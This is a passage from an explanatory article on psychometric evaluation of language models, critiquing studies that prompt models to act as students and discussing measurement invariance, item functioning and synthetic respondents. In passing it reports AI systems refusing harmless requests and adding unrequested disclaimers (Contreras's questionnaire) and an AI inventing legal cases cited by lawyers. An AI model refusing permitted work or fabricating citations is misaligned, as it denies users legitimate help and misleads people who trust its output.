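Even the improvement to 27 points is probably slightly overstated if the researchers chose each model's prompt using the same questions they report results on. The eleven models are also old by now. A stronger model would start further above the average student, so the instruction would have to lower its performance more to match.

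### A flaw in the longest prompt

The longest prompt changed the scores most, but a model that followed it perfectly would still not score like an average student. Suppose that 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 40% of students answer five questions correctly. An average student gets about three right, but a model that judged every question perfectly would get four right, because most students pass the first four. If 70% of students passed each question on a test, the model would get full marks, and if only 40% did, it would get none right.

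Real students are less predictable than this. An average student misses some questions that most students pass and solves some that most fail. To reproduce an average score, a model would have to answer each question correctly with a probability equal to that question's pass rate, instead of always doing what the majority does.

The prompt also relies on the model's ability to predict which questions students find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked open models to estimate the percentage of students who would solve each of 631 NAEP mathematics questions. The estimates were almost useless, as their correlations with the real percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14. GPT-4o did little better. Srivatsa and colleagues also studied one of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B.

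If a model can't identify which questions are hard for students, its score under this prompt depends mainly on how often the prompt leads it to answer wrongly. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, whose prompted results seem to come from the longest prompt in both subjects.

### Three checks for a stand-in student

Srivatsa and colleagues propose three checks that a model should pass before it stands in for real students. They consider these checks necessary but not sufficient.

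- Grade alignment: the model's θ on a representative set of questions falls within the grade's normative band.
- Developmental ordering: the model's ability rises from grade 4 to grade 8 to grade 12.
- Prompt stability: if the model already matches students after a plain request, researchers should use that request. Otherwise they should verify that the grade instruction works equally well in every grade.

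Developmental ordering should not appear in a model's percentiles, because the study compares the model with a different group of students in each grade. A model that imitated the average student perfectly would be at the 50th percentile in grades 4, 8 and 12, even though students improve between those grades. NAEP's average reading scores, on a scale that covers all three grades, are 217, 262 and 285.

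In their conference poster, Srivatsa and colleagues write the check as P4 ≤ P8 ≤ P12, where each P is a percentile within a grade. A perfect imitator would have the same percentile in all three grades, so it would pass only because the check allows ties. With equal random error in each estimate, all six possible orders would be equally likely, and the imitator would pass about one time in six.

In the prompted results, only LearnLM-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-7B pass this check in both subjects. Qwen2.5-7B passes even though it does far worse than an average student in reading, with percentiles of 5.2, 7.8 and 30.2. Mistral-7B stays between the 49th and 69th percentiles on all six tests but fails the check in both subjects.

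A better check would be to give a model the same questions three times, telling it to act as a student in grade 4, then grade 8, then grade 12. Its score should rise each time. Researchers would also need answers to the same questions from real students in different grades to know whether the score rises by the right amount, but NAEP reports results only for the grade each question was meant for, as Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge.

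Prompt stability can also mislead researchers who treat it as good in itself. o3-mini's percentiles changed by at most 4.2 points when it was told to act as a student, which makes it one of the most stable models in the study and also the worst stand-in for a student.

The paper's example of an ordering failure doesn't match its data. It gives Mistral-7B's percentiles after a plain request as 38.3, 17.0 and 40.5, but the results table has 94.3, 84.8 and 83.9 for reading and 63.7, 43.5 and 63.7 for mathematics. The example's percentiles dip by about 20 points in grade 8, as the mathematics results do, so they may come from an earlier run, but neither the paper nor the poster explains the difference. Mistral-7B fails the check whichever figures are used.

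The rows for the two Llama 2 models also seem to be swapped in one of the paper's tables. Under the Rasch model, two models with the same number of correct answers on a test must have the same percentile. In grade 4 mathematics, the accuracy table lists both Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B at 65.85%. The percentile table lists Mistral-7B at 63.7 and Llama 2 70B at 85.5, while Llama 2 13B, listed at 78.05% accuracy, is at 63.7. Exchanging the two Llama 2 rows in either table removes the conflict on all six tests, so this doesn't show which table is correct, and it's best not to draw conclusions about either Llama 2 model by name.

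### Percentiles in the wrong rows

The grade alignment check uses a core band of ±1 logit and an extended band of ±1.5, and treats scores at ±2 or beyond as outliers. The paper gives a percentile range for each. Its own assumption, a standard normal distribution of student ability, leads to different ranges:

| Range of θ | Percentiles in the paper | Correct percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Core, ±1 | 6.68 to 93.32 | 15.87 to 84.13 |
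| Extended, ±1.5 | 2.28 to 97.72 | 6.68 to 93.32 |
| Outlier limit, ±2 | 15.87 to 84.13 | 2.28 to 97.72 |

The paper gives the right three pairs of numbers but assigns each to the wrong band. Read literally, it also contradicts itself, because a model at the 90th percentile would be both inside the core band and an outlier.

The mistake makes the models look more like students. There are 66 prompted results, one for each of the eleven models on each of the six tests. Counting them again with both sets of percentiles gives:

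| Band | Results inside, paper's percentiles | Results inside, correct percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 48 | 41 |
| Extended, including core | 55 | 48 |

The seven results that wrongly count as core include GPT-3.5 Turbo at the 11.7th percentile in grade 8 mathematics and Qwen2.5-7B at the 7.8th in grade 8 reading. Even o3-mini falls in the core band once, at the 86.8th percentile in grade 12 reading. Telling the models to act as a student still helped, since only 25 of the 66 results from a plain request fall in the correct core band.

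Random guessing is a useful test of a band, because a guesser has no knowledge of the subject at all. The study puts guessing at these percentiles:

| | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Reading | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

Guessing falls inside the extended band on four of the six tests if we use the paper's percentiles. With the correct percentiles, it falls clearly outside on five tests and right at the edge on the sixth, grade 12 mathematics.

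The preprint of *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities* (2025) has only one version, from 11 July 2025, so nobody has corrected the bands there. The poster by Srivatsa and colleagues gives the core band correctly, as 15.9 to 84.1, but it labels the extended band, ±1.5, with 2.35 and 97.6, which are close to the correct values for ±2.

The paper credits the bands to Bond and Fox's textbook *Applying the Rasch model* (2015), but that attribution is doubtful. The index of the second edition has no entry for norms, percentiles or bands, and none of the third edition's thirteen chapter titles mentions them. The text could still mention them in passing, but the Rasch model can't supply percentiles without the spread of ability in a particular population. Bond and Fox do index several pages on the error in ability estimates, which the bands don't take into account.

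### What a band can show

Even with the right percentiles, the core band for judging whether a model resembles a fourth-grader would exclude nearly a third of real fourth-graders, because about 32% of a normal population is more than one standard deviation from the mean. A model outside the band may still closely resemble some students.

The distance from the 50th percentile has the same problem. Students' percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so students are 25 points from the middle on average. The prompted models averaged 27 points from it. By this measure they were about as far from the average student as real students are, though neither o3-mini nor Qwen2.5-7B is a good stand-in, as their errors make clear.

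A band that includes most students in one grade also includes many from other grades. The average NAEP reading scores for grades 8 and 12 are only 23 points apart on a 500-point scale. Twelfth-graders' scores almost certainly have a standard deviation of more than 23 points, which would put the average eighth-grader inside the core band for grade 12. A model in that band could therefore be reading at an eighth-grade level. To match a model to one grade, researchers would need to show that it fits that grade better than the neighbouring ones.

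*What are achievement bands?*, from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), describes another kind of band that schools also use. These bands divide the measurement scale into levels, each with a description of what students at that level can typically do. NAEP has similar levels, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. A teacher can learn more from such a description than from a student's distance from the average. But the descriptions are based on students' patterns of success, so a model in the same band may lack some of the listed skills and have others that no student at that level has.

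### Testing for a match

A score may fall inside a band by luck. When Llama 3.1 8B acted as a twelfth-grader, it scored at the 83.9th percentile in reading, just inside the correct core band. It answered 56 of the 67 questions correctly, and one more correct answer would have put it at about the 87th percentile, outside the band.

The uncertainty in θ is much larger than the effect of one question. At that accuracy, the information from the test is at most 67 × 0.836 × 0.164, or 9.2, so the standard error of θ is at least 0.33. A 90% interval runs at least from the 67th percentile to the 94th, so the model's ability could be well inside the band or well outside it.

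As with GPT-4V and South Korea's students, finding no significant difference between a model and the average student doesn't show that they match. Shorter tests make real differences harder to detect, so they make a match easier to claim. With only ten questions, the standard error is at least 0.63, and even a model at the 89th percentile would not differ significantly from the average.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the model is outside the band and accepts a match only if the data make that unlikely. The usual version, known as two one-sided tests, works like this for a core band from −1 to 1:

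1. Choose the band before looking at the results.
2. Estimate θ and its standard error, SE.
3. Check that θ is clearly above the lower edge: (θ + 1)/SE must be more than 1.645.
4. Check that θ is clearly below the upper edge: (1 − θ)/SE must be more than 1.645.
5. Accept the match only if the estimate passes both checks.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval, θ ± 1.645 × SE, to lie inside the band. A model whose true ability is outside the band then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

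Srivatsa and colleagues don't report standard errors, but the number of questions gives a lower limit. A Rasch item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so with n questions the standard error is at least 2/√n. Using that minimum gives the most generous possible version of the test:

| Test | Questions | Minimum standard error | Percentiles that could pass | Prompted results in core band | Results that could pass |
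|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 4 | 82 | 0.22 | 26–74 | 7 | 5 |
| Maths 8 | 106 | 0.19 | 25–75 | 5 | 4 |
| Maths 12 | 61 | 0.26 | 28–72 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading 4 | 101 | 0.20 | 25–75 | 7 | 4 |
| Reading 8 | 72 | 0.24 | 27–73 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading 12 | 67 | 0.24 | 27–73 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 489 | | | 41 | 33 |

So at most 33 of the 66 prompted results could count as demonstrated matches, compared with 48 under the paper's percentiles. The real number is probably lower, because the questions differ in difficulty and many give less than the maximum information.

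Mistral-7B is the only model that could pass on all six tests, but it needed different prompts to do so. Its best prompt in mathematics was the shortest and its best in reading was the longest, which is consistent with the study's conclusion that no single combination of model and prompt worked throughout. The result also needs to be repeated with new questions, because the researchers seem to have picked those prompts for producing scores close to the average on the existing questions.

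All this applies to a band that spans two standard deviations. A closer match requires a narrower band and a longer test. The table gives the minimum number of questions for a model of exactly average ability to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Band | Percentiles | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 16–84 | 35 |
| ±0.5 | 31–69 | 138 |
| ±0.25 | 40–60 | 549 |

None of the six tests is long enough for the ±0.5 band. With the 82 questions in grade 4 mathematics, even an exactly average model would pass less than half the time. The ±0.25 band would need more than the 489 questions in all six tests combined, which cover two subjects and three grades.

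The width of the band should be given in standard deviations of student ability rather than logits, and the right width depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants to know whether a new test is far too hard might accept ±1, but using a model to predict a class's average score would need a much narrower band.

### The right score with the wrong mistakes

A model can pass an equivalence test and still answer unlike a student, because a Rasch θ reflects only how many questions it gets right, not which ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), a paper on predicting question difficulty, cautions that a superficial drop in a model's performance is not enough to show that it simulates students faithfully.

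Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested this more directly in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*. They gave 18 open models 549 NAEP questions on reading, American history and economics, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the four options. Large models tended to put nearly all the probability on one option, so the researchers used temperature scaling to spread it more evenly. They chose the amount of spreading that best fitted the students' answers.

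They then treated each model as a student of average ability. NAEP publishes three-parameter item parameters for these questions and sets average ability at 0, so the researchers could calculate an average student's expected chance of answering each one correctly. The students' actual success rates had a correlation close to 1 with these expected values, but the models' correlations were mostly low. On some grade 4 history questions they were negative, so the models tended to be more confident on questions that students found harder. These correlations are a best case, because the researchers adjusted the models using the same student answers they tested them on.

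The models were no better at predicting which wrong answers students choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a crude rule that gives the correct option one fixed probability on every question and splits the rest equally between the wrong ones. Only a few very large models clearly beat this rule, and only on the easiest part of a separate Cambridge reading test for learners of English.

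Simulating a whole class gives better predictions of difficulty, but the simulated students often favor different wrong answers from real students. Acquaye and colleagues told models to act as up to 300 students at four levels of skill. Combining three of the models gave a correlation of 0.82 between simulated and real success rates in grade 12 mathematics. But the most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched the most popular among real students on only about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model.

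Even that range looks better than it is, because Acquaye and colleagues set the chance level too low. A question with four options has only three wrong ones to choose from, so chance is 33% rather than their 25%, and the weakest result is no better than picking a wrong answer at random. For questions with five options, chance is 25% rather than their 20%.

Results for reading are similar. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to 502 reading questions. The rates at which simulated and real students chose each wrong option had a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.09 for a measure of whether a wrong option attracts weaker students more than stronger ones.

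These mistakes matter for both uses that Srivatsa and colleagues have in mind. A test developer wants to know whether each wrong option tempts students who have misunderstood the subject. Tutoring software has to respond to the errors pupils make, and testing it on a model that makes different errors could mislead its developers.

*PS²* (2026), a paper on simulating students at different levels, sets a more suitable goal. It defines a good simulated student by how closely its responses match those of real students at the same level, for example in how often they choose each answer option. To meet that standard, a model would have to make similar mistakes to those students as well as get a similar score.

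Srivatsa and colleagues had some of the data for such a comparison, because NAEP reports how many students chose each wrong option, but they marked the models' answers only as right or wrong. Checking how often a model's wrong answers matched students' most common wrong answers would help show whether a model like Mistral-7B, which came close to the average score on most tests, makes the same mistakes as students or only gets the same number of questions wrong.

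## Whether a test measures the same thing in a model and a person

If a model reaches a student's score by solving different questions, that is a problem for any human percentile assigned to the model, not only for simulating students. Human item parameters describe how hard each question is for people. If different questions are hard for a model, its θ may not represent the same ability as an equal θ in a person.

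Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use Meredith's definition from 1993, which in this notation is:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

X is the test taker's answers, θ is the ability behind them, g is the test taker's group, and F is the distribution of possible answers. Once we know a test taker's ability, learning their group must not change the answers we expect.

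An item shows differential item functioning when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. A gap in average scores is not enough to show this, since the members of one group may be more able.

### What recall does to a percentile

Suppose a person and a language model both have θ = 1 and take a 20-item Rasch test. Every item has a difficulty of 1 for people, so we expect the person to get ten right. One item and its answer appear on many web pages. The model can reproduce the answer from its training data, so the item's difficulty for the model is −2. The model has a 95% chance of getting that item right, compared with 50% for the person, though it is no better than the person at the other 19 items.

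The model's expected score rises from 10 to about 10.5. An analyst who scores it with the human difficulties gets a θ of 1.09 instead of 1. If human ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one logit, the model moves from the 84th percentile to the 86th. More items of this kind have a much larger effect:

| Items the model recalls | Expected score | Estimated θ | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
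| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 84 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.09 | 86 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 1.46 | 93 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 1.98 | 98 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 4.00 | Over 99.99 |

On a five-item test, recalling one item would be enough to lift the model to the 91st percentile. In the last row, every item is easier by the same amount, so the answers look exactly like those of a model with θ = 4. A test could also underestimate the model's ability, because misreading a diagram would make an item harder for the model than for an equally able person.

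### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that a model's score on a human test is not a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to the reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Test makers calibrate a test on a defined population, and their choice of items and their reading of the scores depend on how those people answer.
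2. A language model does not come from that population.
3. The item parameters may therefore not hold for the model, and they need testing before anyone relies on them.
4. Until someone has validated the test on models, a model's score does not justify a claim about the human trait.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third. Psychometricians often take a test to a new country or language group and check whether the items still work, so using a test on a new population does not by itself make it invalid. The argument therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever quotes the percentile, but it does not show that the percentile is wrong. The paper's title calls for an end to using human tests on AI, which is more than the argument supports.

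Sühr and colleagues raise another objection, which would remain even if the item parameters matched. Psychologists developed concepts of traits such as personality by studying beings with bodies and social lives, and different traits may be useful for describing a model. This matters most when people use a score to predict behaviour outside the test. The paper's example is the bar exam, on which models did well, yet a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. People interpret a lawyer's exam score using assumptions about how lawyers behave, which may not hold for a model with the same score.

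Fang and colleagues, who scored GPT-4V on the TIMSS mathematics scale, concede that the validity of such scores is debatable, since proficiency and thought processes may differ between models and people. They argue that a validated test is still better than an unvalidated benchmark, particularly for comparing models with people. This argument is sound for the human side of the comparison, because experts reviewed the TIMSS items, students piloted them, and a representative sample supplied the scores. Clear questions and correct answer keys also help when testing a model. But the validation was done for students, so it doesn't show whether an item is as hard for a model as for an equally able student. Fang and colleagues call for tests validated on both models and people.

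### Evidence from personality questionnaires

Much of the evidence against invariance comes from personality research. Psychologists check questionnaires with factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. An item's loading measures how closely its answers follow a trait, and the squared loading is the share of the variation in those answers that the trait accounts for.

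Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits 100 times. One item, about being inventive, should reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. They had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered each one the same way every time.

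This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a hundred respondents. The human loadings describe differences between people, and random variation in one person's answers might not follow the Big Five either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that earlier tests in which GPT-4 and other models played different characters also failed to show invariance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of such research, also reports that factor models built on human data fit language models' answers poorly, and that questionnaires about values have the same problem.

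A better design gives the model real differences between people to reproduce. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models facts about real survey participants, often including their earlier answers, and had the models answer as those participants. On the first of two personality questionnaires, Gemma-4-31B-it's answers grouped the items into the expected five groups with every kind of input, and other models' answers often did so fully or partly. So the human structure does not always disappear. But none of the comparisons showed equal loadings in people and their "twins", and the loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items. On the second questionnaire, even the real people's answers did not form five clean groups, so a model's failure to produce them is hard to interpret without human answers to the same items.

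Tests made for AI, which Sühr and colleagues want, do not automatically solve the problem, because a model's answers to a questionnaire can be very reliable yet almost unrelated to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five highly consistent factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual behaviour. The average correlation between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its interval included zero.

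### From personality to mathematics

Contreras's result has no direct counterpart in mathematics. A questionnaire collects descriptions of behaviour, and a model can describe itself as cautious without being cautious. Solving a mathematics question is itself the behaviour being tested, so a model that solves an equation it has not seen before can solve such equations, whatever process produced the answer.

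Average human scores are harder to match by accident on an ability test than on a personality questionnaire. On one Big Five questionnaire with a five-point scale, people's average scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the midpoint. Some items are scored in reverse, so a model that chooses the same option every time also scores near the midpoint and seems to have an ordinary human personality. The same strategy gets a very low score on a mathematics test.

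Even when a model really solves the problems, invariance also requires that the same questions be hard for models and people, and a mathematics test doesn't guarantee this. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard questions are for language models in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, an average of 48% of the items functioned differently from their English versions, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits. The arithmetic in a problem is the same in Swahili as in English, so the shifts presumably come from the models' command of the language or from the translations. A mathematics score can therefore depend on abilities that the test makers did not mean to measure.

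### Chemistry students and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether exams measure the same thing in chatbots and people. The study used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and 40 quantitative items from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

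For each item, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the number of other items the test taker got right, which stands in for ability. G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from zero, the item favours one group among test takers with equal scores on the rest of the test. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of that advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item when at least one of these effects was statistically significant and the group terms together improved the fit by at least a set amount.

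They flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance exam items. The chemistry results show how much similar totals can hide:

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

Across the 22 items, the success rates of students and chatbots have a correlation of about −0.07, so an item's difficulty for students did not predict its difficulty for chatbots. The comparison of total scores therefore depends on which items the test includes. The chatbots lead by 5 percentage points on the whole test and by 12 on the unflagged items, but trail by 3.5 on the flagged ones.

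Two chemistry experts looked for reasons why some items were easier or harder for the chatbots. The chatbots did well on an item whose wrong options are based on the common misconception that table salt consists of atoms. They did badly on diagrams that leave out the solvent molecules and on long calculations with subtle wording. So recall is only one of several things that can affect how hard an item is for a model.

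The researchers also tried the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares the groups within bands of similar scores. It flagged far more items, 17 in chemistry and 29 in the entrance exam. All 20 items that the regression flagged also appear in the published Mantel–Haenszel results, but always in the opposite direction. Zeinfeld and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the methods largely to noise, but noise is unlikely to reverse all 20, so someone probably swapped the labels. The success rates support the regression. The Mantel–Haenszel list has the chatbots at a disadvantage on item 16, although 92% of their answers were correct.

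To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The regression flagged nothing in the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three weak chemistry items, including one of the original ten. This check missed the effect of running the same model many times, because the replacements were separate people, while the 120 chatbot runs came from only six models. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so one model's peculiarity can look like a difference between chatbots and people. The study is therefore good evidence that these six chatbots differed from students, but weaker evidence about other models. The newer chatbots may also have seen the questions in training.

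### Correlating difficulties

Another approach calibrates the items separately on people and on models, then compares the two sets of difficulties. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) use the correlation between the two sets, which they call psychometric alignment, to measure how closely models match a human population.

In simulations with 50 items and two groups of 200, the correlation was 0.95 when the items worked the same way for both. Swapping the difficulties of ten items in one group lowered it to 0.81, and swapping all 50 lowered it to 0.37.

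They then used 50 mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, which had been answered by 150 students, mostly aged 11 or 12. The question difficulties estimated from their answers had a correlation of 0.93 with those from other samples of Eedi students. When language models acted as individual students, using the students' real ages and backgrounds, the best correlation was 0.58, and GPT-4's was 0.20. Smaller models often did better than larger ones. Imitating children is a different task from answering as well as possible, but the pooled results of ten open models that simply answered the questions also had a much lower correlation than the students' results.

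He-Yueya and colleagues show why scores alone cannot reveal the problem. They shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same total, but the correlation between the old and new question difficulties was only 0.07. Because the totals are the same, each shuffled student would also keep the same percentile on a Rasch scale with fixed human difficulties, even though the answers no longer have any connection with what people find easy or hard.

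A high correlation between item difficulties for models and for people doesn't establish invariance. If every item is two logits easier for models, or if their difficulties are twice as spread out, the correlation is still 1. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) distinguishes the order of the items from their actual difficulties. It cites a case where the root mean square error in difficulty was 1.90, although the items ranged only from −2 to 2. If the items were evenly spread over that range, giving every item a difficulty of 0 would have produced an error of about 1.15.

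### Checking one model's answers

Both of these methods need many respondents. With a single model, an analyst can check whether its row of answers looks like a row that a person would produce. One way is to calculate a residual for each item:

z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P))

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success that the human scale predicts at the model's estimated θ. The average of z² over all items is called outfit and should be near 1. Missing an item with a 95% chance of success gives a z² of 19, so one surprising mistake can raise outfit a lot. A related statistic, infit, gives more weight to items near the test taker's ability, so such mistakes affect it less.

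Person-fit statistics often start from something simpler, the number of pairs in which the test taker solved the harder item and failed the easier one. Psychometricians call these Guttman errors. On the three-item test with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, any two correct answers give the same θ, but the patterns fit very differently:

| Items solved | θ | Guttman errors | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two easiest | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
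| The easiest and the hardest | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 |
| The two hardest | 0.80 | 2 | 2.57 |

Three items are far too few for a real check, and longer tests are better at separating unusual response patterns from chance. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used the same chemistry test and a 20-item quantitative test. They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each and calculated four person-fit statistics based on the order of the items. All three chatbots fitted the human pattern significantly worse than students did, on both tests and by all four statistics. The chatbots also differed from one another on most of the statistics, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

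Cutoffs for these statistics should be based on data from people who took the same test. On the computer-skills scale in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, a fixed infit cutoff of 0.70, below which answers are unusually regular, would have flagged 38% of the human records and 43% of the simulated ones.

These checks do not work for the strongest models, which can answer every question on a school test correctly. A Guttman error occurs when a test-taker fails an easier item but passes a harder one, so a perfect score contains none. A model with a perfect score seems to fit the human pattern perfectly, whether it solved the questions or remembered them. Finding out which it did would take harder questions and people able enough to calibrate them.

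### One model under two protocols

Invariance can fail even between two ways of testing the same model. Takayama and Shimizu compared the abilities of 22 models estimated from two databases of MMLU results, holding the item parameters fixed. The estimates shifted between the databases and tended to be higher with HELM, which uses written answers, than with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses option probabilities.

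Much of the gap seems to come from the scoring. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question averages 0.6 when the analyst uses probabilities, but gets full marks when only its top choice counts. When Takayama and Shimizu counted only the most probable option in the leaderboard data, the models' accuracy came much closer to the HELM figures. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so no single correction would remove them. The prompts differed between the databases, and the model versions may have differed too.

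Counting the top choice is usually the fairer rule for a human percentile, because people taking a multiple-choice test also have to choose one option. Any change to the procedure means estimating the percentile again.

### A percentile without a shared trait

Someone could defend human percentiles without claiming that the test measures the same trait in a model and a person. The percentile would then describe only where the model's answers fall on the human scale, just as a ruler can measure a table as well as a person.

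This does support a limited kind of percentile. A Rasch estimate matches the expected score to the actual one, so "84th percentile" can mean that the model got as many of these items right as we would expect from a person at the 84th percentile. That is true however the model produced its answers, and would also be true of the shuffled students. If everyone took the same items, the claim is simpler, because an analyst can count the people with lower scores.

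Without invariance, a model's percentile describes only the set of questions it was given. Suppose the model with θ = 1 takes two versions of the 20-item test, one with ten items that it can recall and one with none. It scores at about the 98th percentile on the first and the 84th on the second. A person with θ = 1 should score at about the 84th on both, because the two versions are equally hard for people. Calibration is used largely because it makes different versions of a test interchangeable for people, but without invariance they are not interchangeable for the model.

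So under the weaker reading, one can say "this model scored like a student at the 84th percentile on this test" but not "this model is at the 84th percentile in mathematics". Most people who quote a percentile want to make the second claim. Sühr and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, which they accept as a way to rank models. Rankings often stay the same on a new version of a benchmark, but according to the evidence Sühr and colleagues cite, this holds only for models trained on the same data, so it doesn't support ranking a model against people.

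Removing every item that functions differently can also remove part of the subject, so it may not rescue the broader claim. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American school tests. Many of the words that predicted differences between groups of students came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, a model that remembers formulas well has a real advantage in a subject where knowing formulas counts. Deleting the formula questions would understate what the model can do, but keeping them makes its percentile depend on how many there are.

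An analyst can avoid choosing by reporting the percentile with and without the flagged items. For the model that recalls five of the 20 items, the analyst would report both the 93rd percentile and the 84th, and list the items that account for the difference.

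## Comparing the spread of human and machine scores

A percentile compares one model with a distribution of people. Researchers who want language models to stand in for a whole group of test takers, for instance when piloting new questions, have to compare two distributions, because a pilot needs weak and strong test takers as well as average ones. In the human distribution, each score belongs to a different person. The machine scores can come from any of four sources:

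| What varies | What the spread reflects | What sets its width |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Differences in size, training and developer | Which models are on the list |
| The run | Randomness in how one model chooses its words | Settings such as temperature, which controls that randomness |
| The prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Which prompts the researcher wrote |
| The described person | How one model's answers change with the description | The descriptions and the instructions |

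A simulated test taker of the last kind is called a synthetic respondent.

None of these is a random sample, which would require a defined population whose members each have a known chance of selection. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that even defining the population of language models is difficult. It isn't clear, for example, whether a model with millions of users should count for more than a variant that nobody uses.

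Lists of models also contain many near-copies. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found that 1,000 models from a public leaderboard included 869 distinct versions and only 50 combinations of model family and size. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture. They belong to six family trees, each starting with a model trained from scratch.

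A standard formula from survey sampling estimates the size of this effect. If n respondents come in groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information about the average as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent respondents. If the 1,000 models formed 50 groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.9, they would carry about as much information about the average as 55 independent models.

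Paquin and Jain argue that the duplication is harmless for item difficulties. When they calibrated the questions on two random halves of the models, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts closely related models in both halves, so the high correlation shows that the difficulties are stable for this mix of families. Splitting the models by family would better test whether the difficulties hold for new families.

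### Why more runs don't mean more test takers

Suppose 60% of models always solve a certain question and the rest never do. Testing 100 unrelated models would give a success rate of about 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Running one model 100 times would give either 0% or 100%, and another thousand runs would give the same result. Repeated runs can make the estimate for that model more precise, but they don't measure how other models perform.

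In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct respondents. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many models, no matter how many times each model is run.

Repeated runs of a language model can vary much less than real students do. In one condition of *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 536 times to predict a typical student's answers to 15 fraction problems. Its answers produced only five patterns of right and wrong, and 64% of the runs had every answer right. The study's 536 real students produced 267 patterns.

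Repeated runs show how much a model's score might change if someone tested it again. Prompt variants similarly show how sensitive the score is to wording. Fang and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-4V eleven different instructions on the TIMSS test, but the spread would have been wider if the instructions had differed more. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Dueñas, Jimenez and Ferro went further and removed information from the questions while varying ChatGPT-3.5's temperature. That can help predict which questions are difficult, but the resulting spread isn't a property of the model alone.

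### Korean adults and their synthetic counterparts

Synthetic respondents look most like a human sample because researchers can match them to one by age, sex and education. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong tested whether this matching also reproduces the spread of scores.

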